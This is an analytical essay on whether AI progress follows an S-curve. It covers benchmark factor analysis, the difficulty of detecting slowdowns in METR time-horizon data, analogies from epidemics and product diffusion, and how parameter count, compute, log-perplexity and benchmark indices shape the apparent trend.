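A common factor can arise without a common mechanism. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, engines and sound systems than cheaper ones, so a factor analysis of cars would find a strong general factor, which would mostly measure how much the maker spent. Brakes and loudspeakers would still work differently and have different limits.

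Psychologists have argued over whether a single general ability explains why test scores correlate since Godfrey Thomson replied to Spearman in 1916. Thomson showed that scores can correlate without one if each test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. Krakauer applies the same distinction to AI, where the common factor in test scores could come from the transformer design and the way developers train it, or from overlapping training data and the steady improvement of newer models.

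Inputs clearly account for some of the correlation between benchmarks. Kearns found that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he removed the effect of model size. Much of the correlation remained, but size is only one input. Developers who can afford larger models can usually also afford better data, more skilled staff and more training after the base stage, all of which could raise many scores together.

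Even if a single mechanism produced all the scores, factor analysis could not show that their curves have the same shape. Before comparing benchmarks, researchers rescale each one to the same average and spread, which removes differences in how fast scores rise. In Krakauer's data, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose by about 9 points a year, while those on MATH rose by about 34, yet two such benchmarks can correlate almost perfectly. Epoch AI's finding that progress accelerated on three measures but not on WeirdML is therefore compatible with a strong common factor.

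Past correlations between skills are also a poor guide to whether their ceilings differ. Suppose one skill follows the logistic curve from the earlier example, with a ceiling of 100, and another follows the matching exponential. Over the first seven years their correlation is above 0.99, and a factor analysis would group them as one ability. Forecasters would most like to tell such skills apart while both are far below their limits, but during that period the skills improve together.

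The factor analyses also cover only part of the category, because they compare language models on tests that language models can take. Zhu excluded the one benchmark that required images because too few models had scores on it. The analyses also leave out AlphaFold, GraphCast and the software in driverless cars. Ho (2026) writes that AI is helping astronomers, particle physicists and chemists, but that a general model able to transfer knowledge across the natural sciences "remains unfulfilled". The evidence for a common factor therefore supports a single curve for language models much better than a single curve for AI.

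Whether one curve can adequately describe progress in language models depends on what stops the growth. If buyers stopped paying more for cars, improvement in brakes, engines and sound systems would probably slow at about the same time, while a limit on how good a loudspeaker can sound would affect only sound systems. A shortage of chips or money could slow most AI abilities together. If only good training examples for legal judgement were scarce, mathematical ability could keep improving, even if the two had improved together before.

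## Whether a bend can be located before it happens

Even if a single curve described language models well, forecasters would still have to work out how far along the curve the models are. Growth slows on the lower part of an S-curve, but too slightly to detect with current measurements of AI.

### How small the early slowdown is

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r(1 − f/K), where f is the current value and K is the ceiling, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate. The table shows a quantity that at first doubles every four months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon. The third column compares it with an exponential that keeps doubling every four months.

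| Share of ceiling reached | Current doubling time | Shortfall from the exponential | Time left until the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months | 1% | 27 months |
| 5% | 4.2 months | 5% | 17 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 10% | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months | 25% | 6 months |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 50% | 0 months |

The shortfall equals the share of the ceiling reached, because dividing the logistic formula by its exponential approximation gives exactly 1 − f/K. A forecaster who wants to know whether a quantity is at a tenth of its ceiling or at a hundredth must therefore tell a 10% shortfall from a 1% one. The midpoint is about a year away in the first case and more than two years away in the second.

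Yearly growth gives no better warning. A quantity that reaches a tenth of its ceiling today grew 7.3-fold over the past year, compared with 8-fold for the exponential. It will grow 4.7-fold over the next year, 1.9-fold the year after, and 1.1-fold the year after that.

### Measurement error on recent models

METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5 to 66 hours, spans a 13-fold range. At four months per doubling, 13-fold growth takes almost 15 months, which is longer than the S-curve takes to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to its midpoint.

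That comparison overstates the problem. In a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a member of METR's staff explained that the intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the tasks, which affects all models together. If METR's tasks are easier than it thinks, every horizon estimate is too long, but the shape of the trend stays the same.

Errors that fall mainly on the newest models do more damage, because a bend would first appear in those models' results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes several:

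- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models, it changed the result by no more than 5% to 10%.
- Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9. The model's record improved, but the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% sooner.
- Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve gave horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5.
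- Correcting for errors in the human times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its own work, which lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. On a chart, a 20% cut to the newest result looks much like the slowdown of an S-curve that has reached a fifth of its ceiling.

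Adding longer tasks narrows the uncertainty in time-horizon estimates only until models catch up. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) then raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for existing models. But the interval for Opus 4.6, released in February, was proportionally as wide as the old one for Opus 4.5.

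A standard regression calculation shows how accurate the measurements would need to be. Suppose an evaluator measures 13 models, one every two months for two years, and estimates the starting level, the growth rate and the bend from those results alone. The errors are independent of each other. For the bend to be twice its own standard error, each measurement must typically be accurate to within:

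- 2.5%, if the last model is at a tenth of the ceiling;
- 7%, if it is at a quarter;
- 15%, if it has reached the midpoint.

A long run of older results would relax the first requirement to about 7% if the underlying growth rate had stayed the same throughout. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2023, so its older results can't relax the requirement. The choice of curve alone can change Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of 1.5, so METR's measurements are far less accurate than needed, even at the midpoint.

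### Predicting the peak of an epidemic

Epidemiologists have daily data and understand how infections spread, yet they also struggle to predict turning points. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tried to forecast the peak of Spain's first wave of COVID-19 from data for 1 to 29 March. Spain had closed its schools on 11 March and begun a strict lockdown on 14 March, and the curve of active cases was already bending.

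Their model adds confinement to the usual groups of susceptible, infected and recovered people. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, so a share p/(p + q) eventually remains exposed. If β is the rate of infection and λ the rate at which infected people recover or die, the growth rate of active cases changes as follows:

- before the lockdown: β − λ
- once confinement has taken full effect: β · p/(p + q) − λ

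With typical values from their fit, β is 0.425 per day, λ is 0.021 and about 10% of people remain exposed. The doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, but cases keep growing exponentially until too few people are left to infect. If the lockdown had left fewer than 5% exposed, cases would have peaked and fallen. The curve bends in both situations, and the two are hard to tell apart early in the lockdown.

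Castro and colleagues estimated a range of parameter values compatible with the data. Only 26% of the resulting forecasts had a peak, and in the other 74% the lockdown merely slowed the spread. Active cases peaked around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended. No analysis of the earlier case counts could have revealed that decision, so the peak doesn't show that the forecast was bad.

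A slowdown in METR's series would be similarly ambiguous. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the line on METR's chart would bend, but growth would still be exponential. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to the data would find a ceiling anyway, because every logistic curve has one.

Three exact points completely determine a logistic curve, so exact data would be enough if the curve were known to be logistic. Castro and colleagues conclude that better data would not be enough, because their model also gave widely diverging forecasts when fitted to error-free artificial data. But their fitting method still allowed for errors of unknown size. In practice, though, nobody has exact data or certainty about the shape. Even with data from three weeks after the peak, Castro and colleagues' forecasts of when Spain would fall below 1,000 active cases spanned about three months.

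Turning points are easier to recognise afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* examines the two-wave SARS outbreak in Toronto in 2003 and finds that its method could have detected the three turning points 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. One day after the last turning point, the method estimated an eventual total of 223 cases across both waves, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate rose to 271, and by early June it had settled at about 249.

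The Toronto researchers had new data every day, so a delay of 5 to 10 days meant waiting for 5 to 10 data points. Over 14 months in 2024 and 2025, about eight models set a new record on METR's time-horizon measure. At that rate, 5 to 10 new records would take roughly 9 to 17 months. The comparison is loose, since case counts and time horizons have different errors, but a forecaster who waits for clear evidence of a bend in AI could easily wait a year.

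### Ceilings estimated from part of a curve

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured how accurately forecasters can estimate the ceiling when the underlying curve is logistic. They made about 35,000 fits to simulated data that covered different portions of the curve and contained different amounts of error. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence.

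This is a respectable result for studying a curve that has reached its midpoint, but it is little help in predicting the midpoint, because data that cover half the range already extend to it. The simulations also assumed a logistic curve, which AI forecasters cannot take for granted.

Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, draws on more than 15,000 further fits to real data and warns that fitted curves tend to flatten too early and too low. He therefore makes several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. He accepts that his method depends on judgement, so two careful analysts could get different ceilings from the same data.

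Modis also says that an S-curve should describe a well-defined "species" that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. Language models trained with one method might qualify, but general-purpose AI fits poorly because each new design changes what the category includes. He adds that a forecast holds only while the kinds of event in the historical data continue. If competitors often launched better products during that period, the fitted curve already allows for more such launches. By this reasoning, a curve fitted to time horizons since 2019 already allows for inventions like reasoning models, so it would be a mistake to treat the next one as an outside shock.

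Marketing researchers found a similar bias in adoption curves. They often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969 to describe how people take up a new product:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who already have the product. The coefficient of innovation, p, represents people who adopt independently of others, and the coefficient of imitation, q, represents the influence of existing adopters. (These are different from the p and q in the epidemic model.) The number of adopters so far is F times m, the total number of eventual adopters. If p is zero, the equation is the same as Verhulst's.

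A 1990 review of earlier studies found average values of about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, with time in years. A product with those values gains new adopters fastest after a little over six years, when 46% of its eventual adopters have it. A forecaster who knew p, q and m could predict that date at launch, but forecasters usually have to estimate all three from early sales.

Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien tested such estimates in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997). They noted that the fitted ceiling often lies close to the latest number of adopters, whatever that number is. They refitted the Bass model for twelve innovations as later data came in, and found that the estimates changed simply because the data covered a longer period. On average, each 10% rise in the number of adopters raised the estimated ceiling by about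 5% and lowered the estimate of q by about 10%.

Real products might behave this way because their markets do expand, so Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated adoption that followed the Bass model exactly, and the estimates still drifted. Under conditions typical of marketing studies, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and q 30% too high. They attribute the drift to data that contain too little information for the number of parameters. When they added parameters to make the model more realistic for six innovations, the drift got worse.

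A later study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates can drift in the opposite direction when the adoption curve is skewed differently, so fitted ceilings are not always too low, and a forecaster can't correct them by simply adding 20%. But the Wharton team's simple sigmoid did follow the pattern of a ceiling just above the latest data. Its ceiling was about 200 minutes when the best model in its data had reached 162.

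### Technologies that improve in steps

All of these methods assume that the quantity follows an S-curve, but technological performance may not. The business scholar Clayton Christensen examined disk drives in two 1992 papers. Individual components improved along S-curves, but they flattened at different levels at different firms. Some manufacturers replaced their ferrite recording heads because they believed the technology was near its limit, while others got far better performance from it. Firms that switched early gained no strategic advantage.

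Christensen concluded that forecasting that a technology has matured may itself slow its progress, because firms stop investing in whatever they expect to level off. If developers and investors decided that language models were close to their limit and moved their money elsewhere, progress would slow whether or not the limit was real, and the forecast would seem correct.

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested the S-curve on 14 technologies from four markets, including computer memory and display monitors. They found that performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, which contradicted the idea of a single S-curve. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors, for example, first exceeded the resolution of older cathode-ray monitors in 1996, fell behind for a few years, and took a lasting lead in 2001.

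Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built on that observation to test forecasting models in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They collected performance records for 25 technologies in six markets, fitted several models to all but the last five years of each record, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their own model, Step And Wait, predicts the size of a technology's next jump and when it will come, using the technology's past and the behaviour of the other technologies. Another method assumed that performance would not change. The table gives the median error for forecasts based only on past performance.

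| Method | Median error (log scale) | Equivalent to being wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| No change | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 1.57 |

All three S-curves did worse than assuming no progress at all, and the exponential did worst. The results therefore give little support to people who expect AI's trend to continue. When Sood and colleagues added information such as each technology's age and number of competitors, the exponential and logistic curves had similar errors of 0.30 and 0.31, and Step And Wait's error fell to 0.13.

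The contest somewhat favours steps. Sood and colleagues designed the winning model themselves. They also recorded the best product on sale each year, so performance stayed flat whenever nobody launched a better one. Many of the technologies were also old. Incandescent lamps, introduced in 1879, improved about once every 20 years on average, so a five-year forecast of "no change" is hard to beat. Leading AI models, by contrast, have improved several times a year.

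Still, a pause is hard to interpret when a technology improves in steps. Liquid-crystal displays went an average of 3.3 years between improvements, then improved by about 65% at a time. An observer who saw no progress for three years and concluded that the technology had reached its ceiling would usually have been wrong. New AI models also arrive in discrete releases, so a few disappointing months could be the flat part of a step, and one outstanding model could be the jump.

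### How far AI adoption has come

Adoption should be easier to place on a curve because the share of firms using a technology cannot exceed 100%, though the actual ceiling may be much lower. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). If half of all firms will eventually use AI, a logistic curve puts adoption at its midpoint, where growth is fastest. If all firms will, adoption is only a quarter of the way to its ceiling, and growth will still speed up.

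The two possibilities are very hard to tell apart by looking at recent growth. Suppose 25% of firms use AI today and that share is rising by 6 percentage points a year. The table shows a logistic curve for each ceiling.

| Year | Half of firms eventually adopt | All firms eventually adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 14% | 15% |
| One year ago | 19% | 19% |
| Today | 25% | 25% |
| In one year | 31% | 31% |
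| In two years | 36% | 39% |
| In five years | 46% | 62% |
| In ten years | 50% | 89% |

The curves stay within about a percentage point of each other for three years but are 39 points apart after ten. A survey would need to be very consistent to tell them apart today. The Bass model doesn't remove the difficulty, because with the average values of p and q, new adoption would peak when 23% of firms had adopted under the lower ceiling and when 46% had under the higher one.

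More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, so a ceiling of one half cannot apply to every industry. It could still apply to the economy as a whole if enough restaurants, builders and hairdressers never adopt AI.

A more basic problem is that "using AI" has no fixed meaning. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. If every employee could eventually do both, occasional use has just passed its midpoint, while daily use is about a third of the way to its midpoint. The same survey can therefore support a claim that adoption is past its fastest growth or that it is still at an early stage.

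Gallup's figures are compatible with the Census Bureau's because Gallup counts people and the Census Bureau counts businesses. A firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000 in the share of businesses, and an employee can use a chatbot even if the firm hasn't adopted AI.

Changing the wording of a survey question can also move measured adoption as much as a year or more of growth does. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in producing goods or services. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the reported share rose from about 10% to about 17%. Anyone who fitted a curve across that change without adjusting for it would have seen a surge in adoption that came from the new wording.

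The same answer to the same question can mean different things in different years. A shop that asked a chatbot to write an advertisement in 2024 and now has an agent do its bookkeeping is counted as one user both times. As software companies build AI into search engines, spreadsheets and email, firms may also become users without deciding to, or use AI without knowing it. The share of firms using AI could then approach 100% while the amount of work AI does is still small and growing quickly.

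### Finding a bend early

A forecaster can do better with information from outside the curve, especially knowledge of what limits the growth. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* illustrates this with the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016. From case counts alone, estimates of the final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes carry Zika, and their numbers drop sharply from May each year, so the turning point would probably come before then. When the researchers assumed a plausible date for the turning point, their estimates of the final size converged as they added data. The closer the assumed date was to the real one, the closer the estimate came to the result from the full data.

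If a quantity doubles every four months, a tenfold error in estimating its ceiling moves the estimated midpoint by only about 13 months. For the time horizon, however, nobody has even a rough estimate of the ceiling. A shortage of electricity or money may limit how fast developers can train models, but that does not directly set a maximum task length.

The alternative is a leading indicator, a quantity that changes before the one being forecast. In an epidemic, mobile phone data can show people staying at home before case counts change. For AI adoption, the Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and a drop in planned adoption should appear before a drop in new users. The share of computing and publishing firms using AI is also useful. If it levelled off at 70%, a ceiling near 100% for all firms would be hard to believe.

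Chip orders and data centre construction are natural candidates for leading indicators of AI capability, because they determine much of the computing power available a year or two later. But the relationship between computing power and capability can change, for instance if researchers find more efficient ways to train models. AI forecasters also have no record of past slowdowns to check these indicators against, whereas epidemiologists can use earlier outbreaks that rose and fell. METR's series has sped up at least once but has not yet had a lasting slowdown.

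## What number should stand for AI capability

Forecasters who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether AI progress is slowing, because they plot different quantities. Some plot model size or computing power, while others plot prediction error, test scores or the length of the tasks a model can complete. The same progress can look like a straight line, an exponential or an S-curve, depending on the quantity plotted.

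### How the scale changes the shape

Suppose AI systems have an underlying ability, θ, that rises by one unit a year. An index equal to θ rises in a straight line. A time horizon proportional to exp(θ) grows exponentially. A test score equal to σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function and b is the test's difficulty, follows an S-curve. In the table, the horizon starts at one minute, and the two tests have difficulties of 4 and 8.

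| Year | Index | Time horizon | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 minute | 2% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2 | 7 minutes | 12% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 55 minutes | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 6 | 6.7 hours | 88% | 12% |
| 8 | 8 | 50 hours | 98% | 50% |

In year 6, someone using the easier test would conclude that progress passed its inflection point two years earlier. Someone using the harder test would conclude that it was just taking off, and someone using the horizon would see exponential growth at the same rate as before. All three have the same information, since anyone can calculate one column from another. For example, the score on the easier test is h/(h + 55), where h is the horizon in minutes.

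We therefore can't say whether AI is on an S-curve, or whether its progress is slowing down, until we choose a scale. If a horizon of one minute grows 8-fold, then 4-fold, then 2-fold in successive years, its percentage growth is falling fast, but it gains 7 minutes, then 24, then 32, so its growth in minutes is speeding up.

Some facts hold on every scale. A system that beats its predecessors on one measure of θ also beats them on any other measure that rises with θ, and if systems stopped improving, every curve would go flat. A forecast on a stated scale can also be plainly right or wrong. The Wharton team's simple sigmoid, for example, had a ceiling of about 200 minutes, which later models passed.

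### Parameter count

Parameter count was a reasonable guide to capability while developers trained their models in similar ways. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was far more capable than GPT-2, with 1.5 billion. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that parameter count could be badly misleading by comparing two of their models that took about the same computing power to train. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test.

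The formula that the researchers fitted to their experiments explains the result:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the model's log-perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, N is its parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is how much the model's limited size adds to L, and the third is how much its limited training data adds. These terms are 0.05 and 0.25 for Gopher, and 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lowered L by about 0.03, but its smaller training set raised L by about 0.09.

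Developers later found other ways to get more from smaller models. In 2024, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude 3 Opus on several benchmarks at a fifth of the price, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. The article also cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a large Claude 3.5 Opus but used it to generate training data for Sonnet instead of releasing it. If so, part of Sonnet's ability came from 3.5 Opus's parameters, which Sonnet's own parameter count does not include.

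Many recent models also use only some of their parameters at a time. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, so its size differs 18-fold depending on which number an analyst uses. The active count is no better a guide to quality. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, found that Meta's Llama Scout predicted text substantially worse than models with far fewer active parameters.

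An operator can use parameter count to estimate how much memory a model needs. Another drawback of using it to measure progress, though, is that the leading American developers stopped publishing it years ago.

### Training compute

Training compute for a language model is roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used for each token and D is the number of training tokens. It therefore accounts for data as well as size. By this measure, Gopher and Chinchilla are nearly equal, at 5 to 6 × 10²³ operations. This is closer to their relative capability than the parameter count, which is four times higher for Gopher.

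European regulators also moved from parameters to compute. A non-binding recital in the EU's 2024 AI Act treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general enough to count as general-purpose AI. In the European Commission's guidelines from July 2025, the indicator is instead more than 10²³ operations of training compute, plus the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission chose that figure as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, which would be about 17 trillion tokens by the formula above. The threshold is only indicative, so a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute was used to train it.

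The Act itself sets a second threshold, at 10²⁵ operations. The law presumes that models above this threshold pose systemic risk and places extra duties on their developers. The Commission can change this figure as technology advances. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶.

Fixed compute thresholds become less reliable measures of capability as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth as many. The EU's second threshold therefore covers GPT-4 but not the more capable DeepSeek-V3.

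Training compute can fall while capability rises. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT generations each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. A chart of pretraining compute would therefore have shown a decline in August 2025, the month GPT-5 set a record on METR's time horizon. Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean that training compute is growing faster, either. When METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, it was confident that faster compute growth was not the reason.

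Training compute also omits the compute used after training. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹³ operations for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times more and may solve a much harder problem, yet its training compute is the same in both cases. Training compute remains a good measure of how much developers invest, and outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity. It measures capability only to the extent that each operation yields the same amount of capability from year to year.

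### Log-perplexity

Measuring what training achieved would avoid some of these problems. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers compare their base models by log-perplexity. He wanted them to agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they would not cross until they could monitor AI systems better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he suggested no figure for the first limit and no date.

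To measure log-perplexity, a developer shows the model text that it did not see in training and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero. Reversing the logarithm turns a score into the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave the correct tokens. The third column below shows this probability, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

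| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities that Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test text as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki chose code because OpenAI relies most on the figures measured on it, and he concedes that it would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

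Pachocki argues for perplexity as the measure on the grounds that most new abilities begin in pretraining, and that later training and clever prompting mainly draw them out. A benchmark stays useful for a few years, while researchers have tracked perplexity since before GPT-2. Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects better algorithms, since a more efficient method reaches a lower perplexity with the same number of operations.

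Log-perplexity can also miss large gains in capability. In OpenAI's published figures, it barely improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with the unusually large GPT-4.5 as the main exception. By this measure alone, progress would seem to have plateaued for almost three years. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's best model rose about 90-fold, from 4 minutes to 6 hours. Most of that gain came from training models to reason and act, and Pachocki acknowledges that such training does not lower perplexity.

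Since GPT-5.3, the score has fallen steeply. Pachocki attributes the drop mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automated research, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. This chart shows progress at OpenAI stalling in 2023 and accelerating sharply in 2026, whereas Epoch AI's index shows the acceleration starting in April 2024.

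Part of the flat stretch could be an artefact of how developers cut text into tokens, because log-perplexity is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one model divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 90, the first scores 0.90 and the second gets a worse score of 1.00. OpenAI changed its method of cutting text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new method produces fewer tokens from the company's code and OpenAI didn't correct for this, later models would look worse than they are. Taylor and McCoy propose adjusting scores for the difference. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would also work.

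Comparisons between companies' models have the same difficulty, and the models are also trained on different data. Microsoft could report that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two models split text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use the test data. Other developers would need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

A lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct answers, either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model that becomes more confident gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises enough to match, but that the less accurate of two models can still have the better perplexity. For example, suppose a quiz has two options per question. Model A picks the right answer 80% of the time, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 when it picks correctly and 0.4 when it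 doesn't. Model B picks the right answer only 70% of the time, and its corresponding probabilities are 0.8 and 0.45. B has the better log-perplexity, 0.40 against 0.59, even though it is wrong 50% more often.

Log-perplexity is hard to use in an argument about S-curves mainly because its floor is unknown. No model can predict code perfectly, because programmers make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. The Chinchilla formula estimates a floor of 1.69 for its own data, but nobody knows the figure for OpenAI's code. If it were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove 15%. The curve must flatten near the floor, but Pachocki expects small improvements there to bring larger leaps in ability. Log-perplexity could then level off while progress accelerates in everything people use the models for.

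Pachocki also described his thresholds in hindsight. He says it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he doesn't know what to expect at 0.68 to 0.70. The match between a score and an ability could be partly a coincidence of timing, because nearly everything about AI models has improved over the same years. Even an accurate forecast of log-perplexity may therefore be of little help in predicting what the next model will do.

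### Test scores

Benchmarks measure abilities people recognise, such as solving a mathematics problem or finding a security flaw. But scores level off as they approach the maximum, even while ability keeps rising.

This has misled people about actual models. In August 2025, New Scientist described GPT-5's gains as modest and as a sign that progress was slowing. According to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, the reporter gave two examples when asked which benchmarks he had in mind, and one was MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 had scored about 44% on it and GPT-4 about 86%, so GPT-5 could have gained at most about 14 points, compared with GPT-4's 42. On a composite of harder tests, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69.

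Scores on newer tests are also nearing the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the security benchmark ExploitBench. Under the logistic model, going from 98% to 99.9% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 95%, but a chart of percentages would show the first gain as less than two points. That gain would also be hard to measure, because on a test of a few hundred questions, one wrong answer in the key can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

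Converting scores to log-odds, ln(score/(1 − score)), straightens the S-curve. But a perfect score converts to infinity, so the conversion works only while the model still gets something wrong.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI extends this idea across many tests. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from the scoring of human exams, and assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is:

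score = σ(aᵦ · (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

Cₘ is the model's capability and Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope aᵦ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When it is steep, they climb from almost 0% to almost 100% over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together.

This connects models that never took the same test. Suppose, for example, that every slope is 1. An old model scores 50% on test X and a middle model scores 88%, which puts the middle model two units higher. On the harder test Y, the middle model scores 27% and a new model scores 73%, so the new model is two units above the middle one and four above the old one.

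Epoch AI has to set the zero and the unit of its capability scale by convention, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. It once scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at about 150.

The equal steps along the scale also rest on an assumption, that every benchmark's scores follow a logistic curve. If Epoch AI replaced C with exp(C) and changed the curve to compensate, the index would fit the scores equally well, but linear progress would become exponential. The data alone establish mainly the order of the models. Physicists had a similar problem with early thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so equal steps on a mercury thermometer were not quite equal on an alcohol one. Thermodynamics eventually gave physicists a scale that does not depend on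 any liquid, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability.

The choice of benchmarks can also distort the trend. Researchers design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of the tests added since 2024 involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where the newest models are strongest. On average, the slopes of these tests are about one and a half times as steep as those of older ones. If the logistic assumption is slightly wrong for the newer tests, steady progress could look like an acceleration in 2024. METR's series might have the same problem, because its shortest tasks come from a different set than most of the others, and models progressed from one set to the other at about the same time.

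This would weaken Epoch AI's evidence of acceleration, because two measures with the same flaw do not confirm each other. It is also consistent with the result from WeirdML, the only test that showed no change of pace. But reasoning models arrived in the same year and are a simpler explanation. Epoch AI's method also allows for steeper tests, as long as their scores follow the assumed curve. Nobody has demonstrated the artefact or ruled it out.

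A ten-point gain on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. Anthropic's version also has the same bias as its tests. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

### The time horizon

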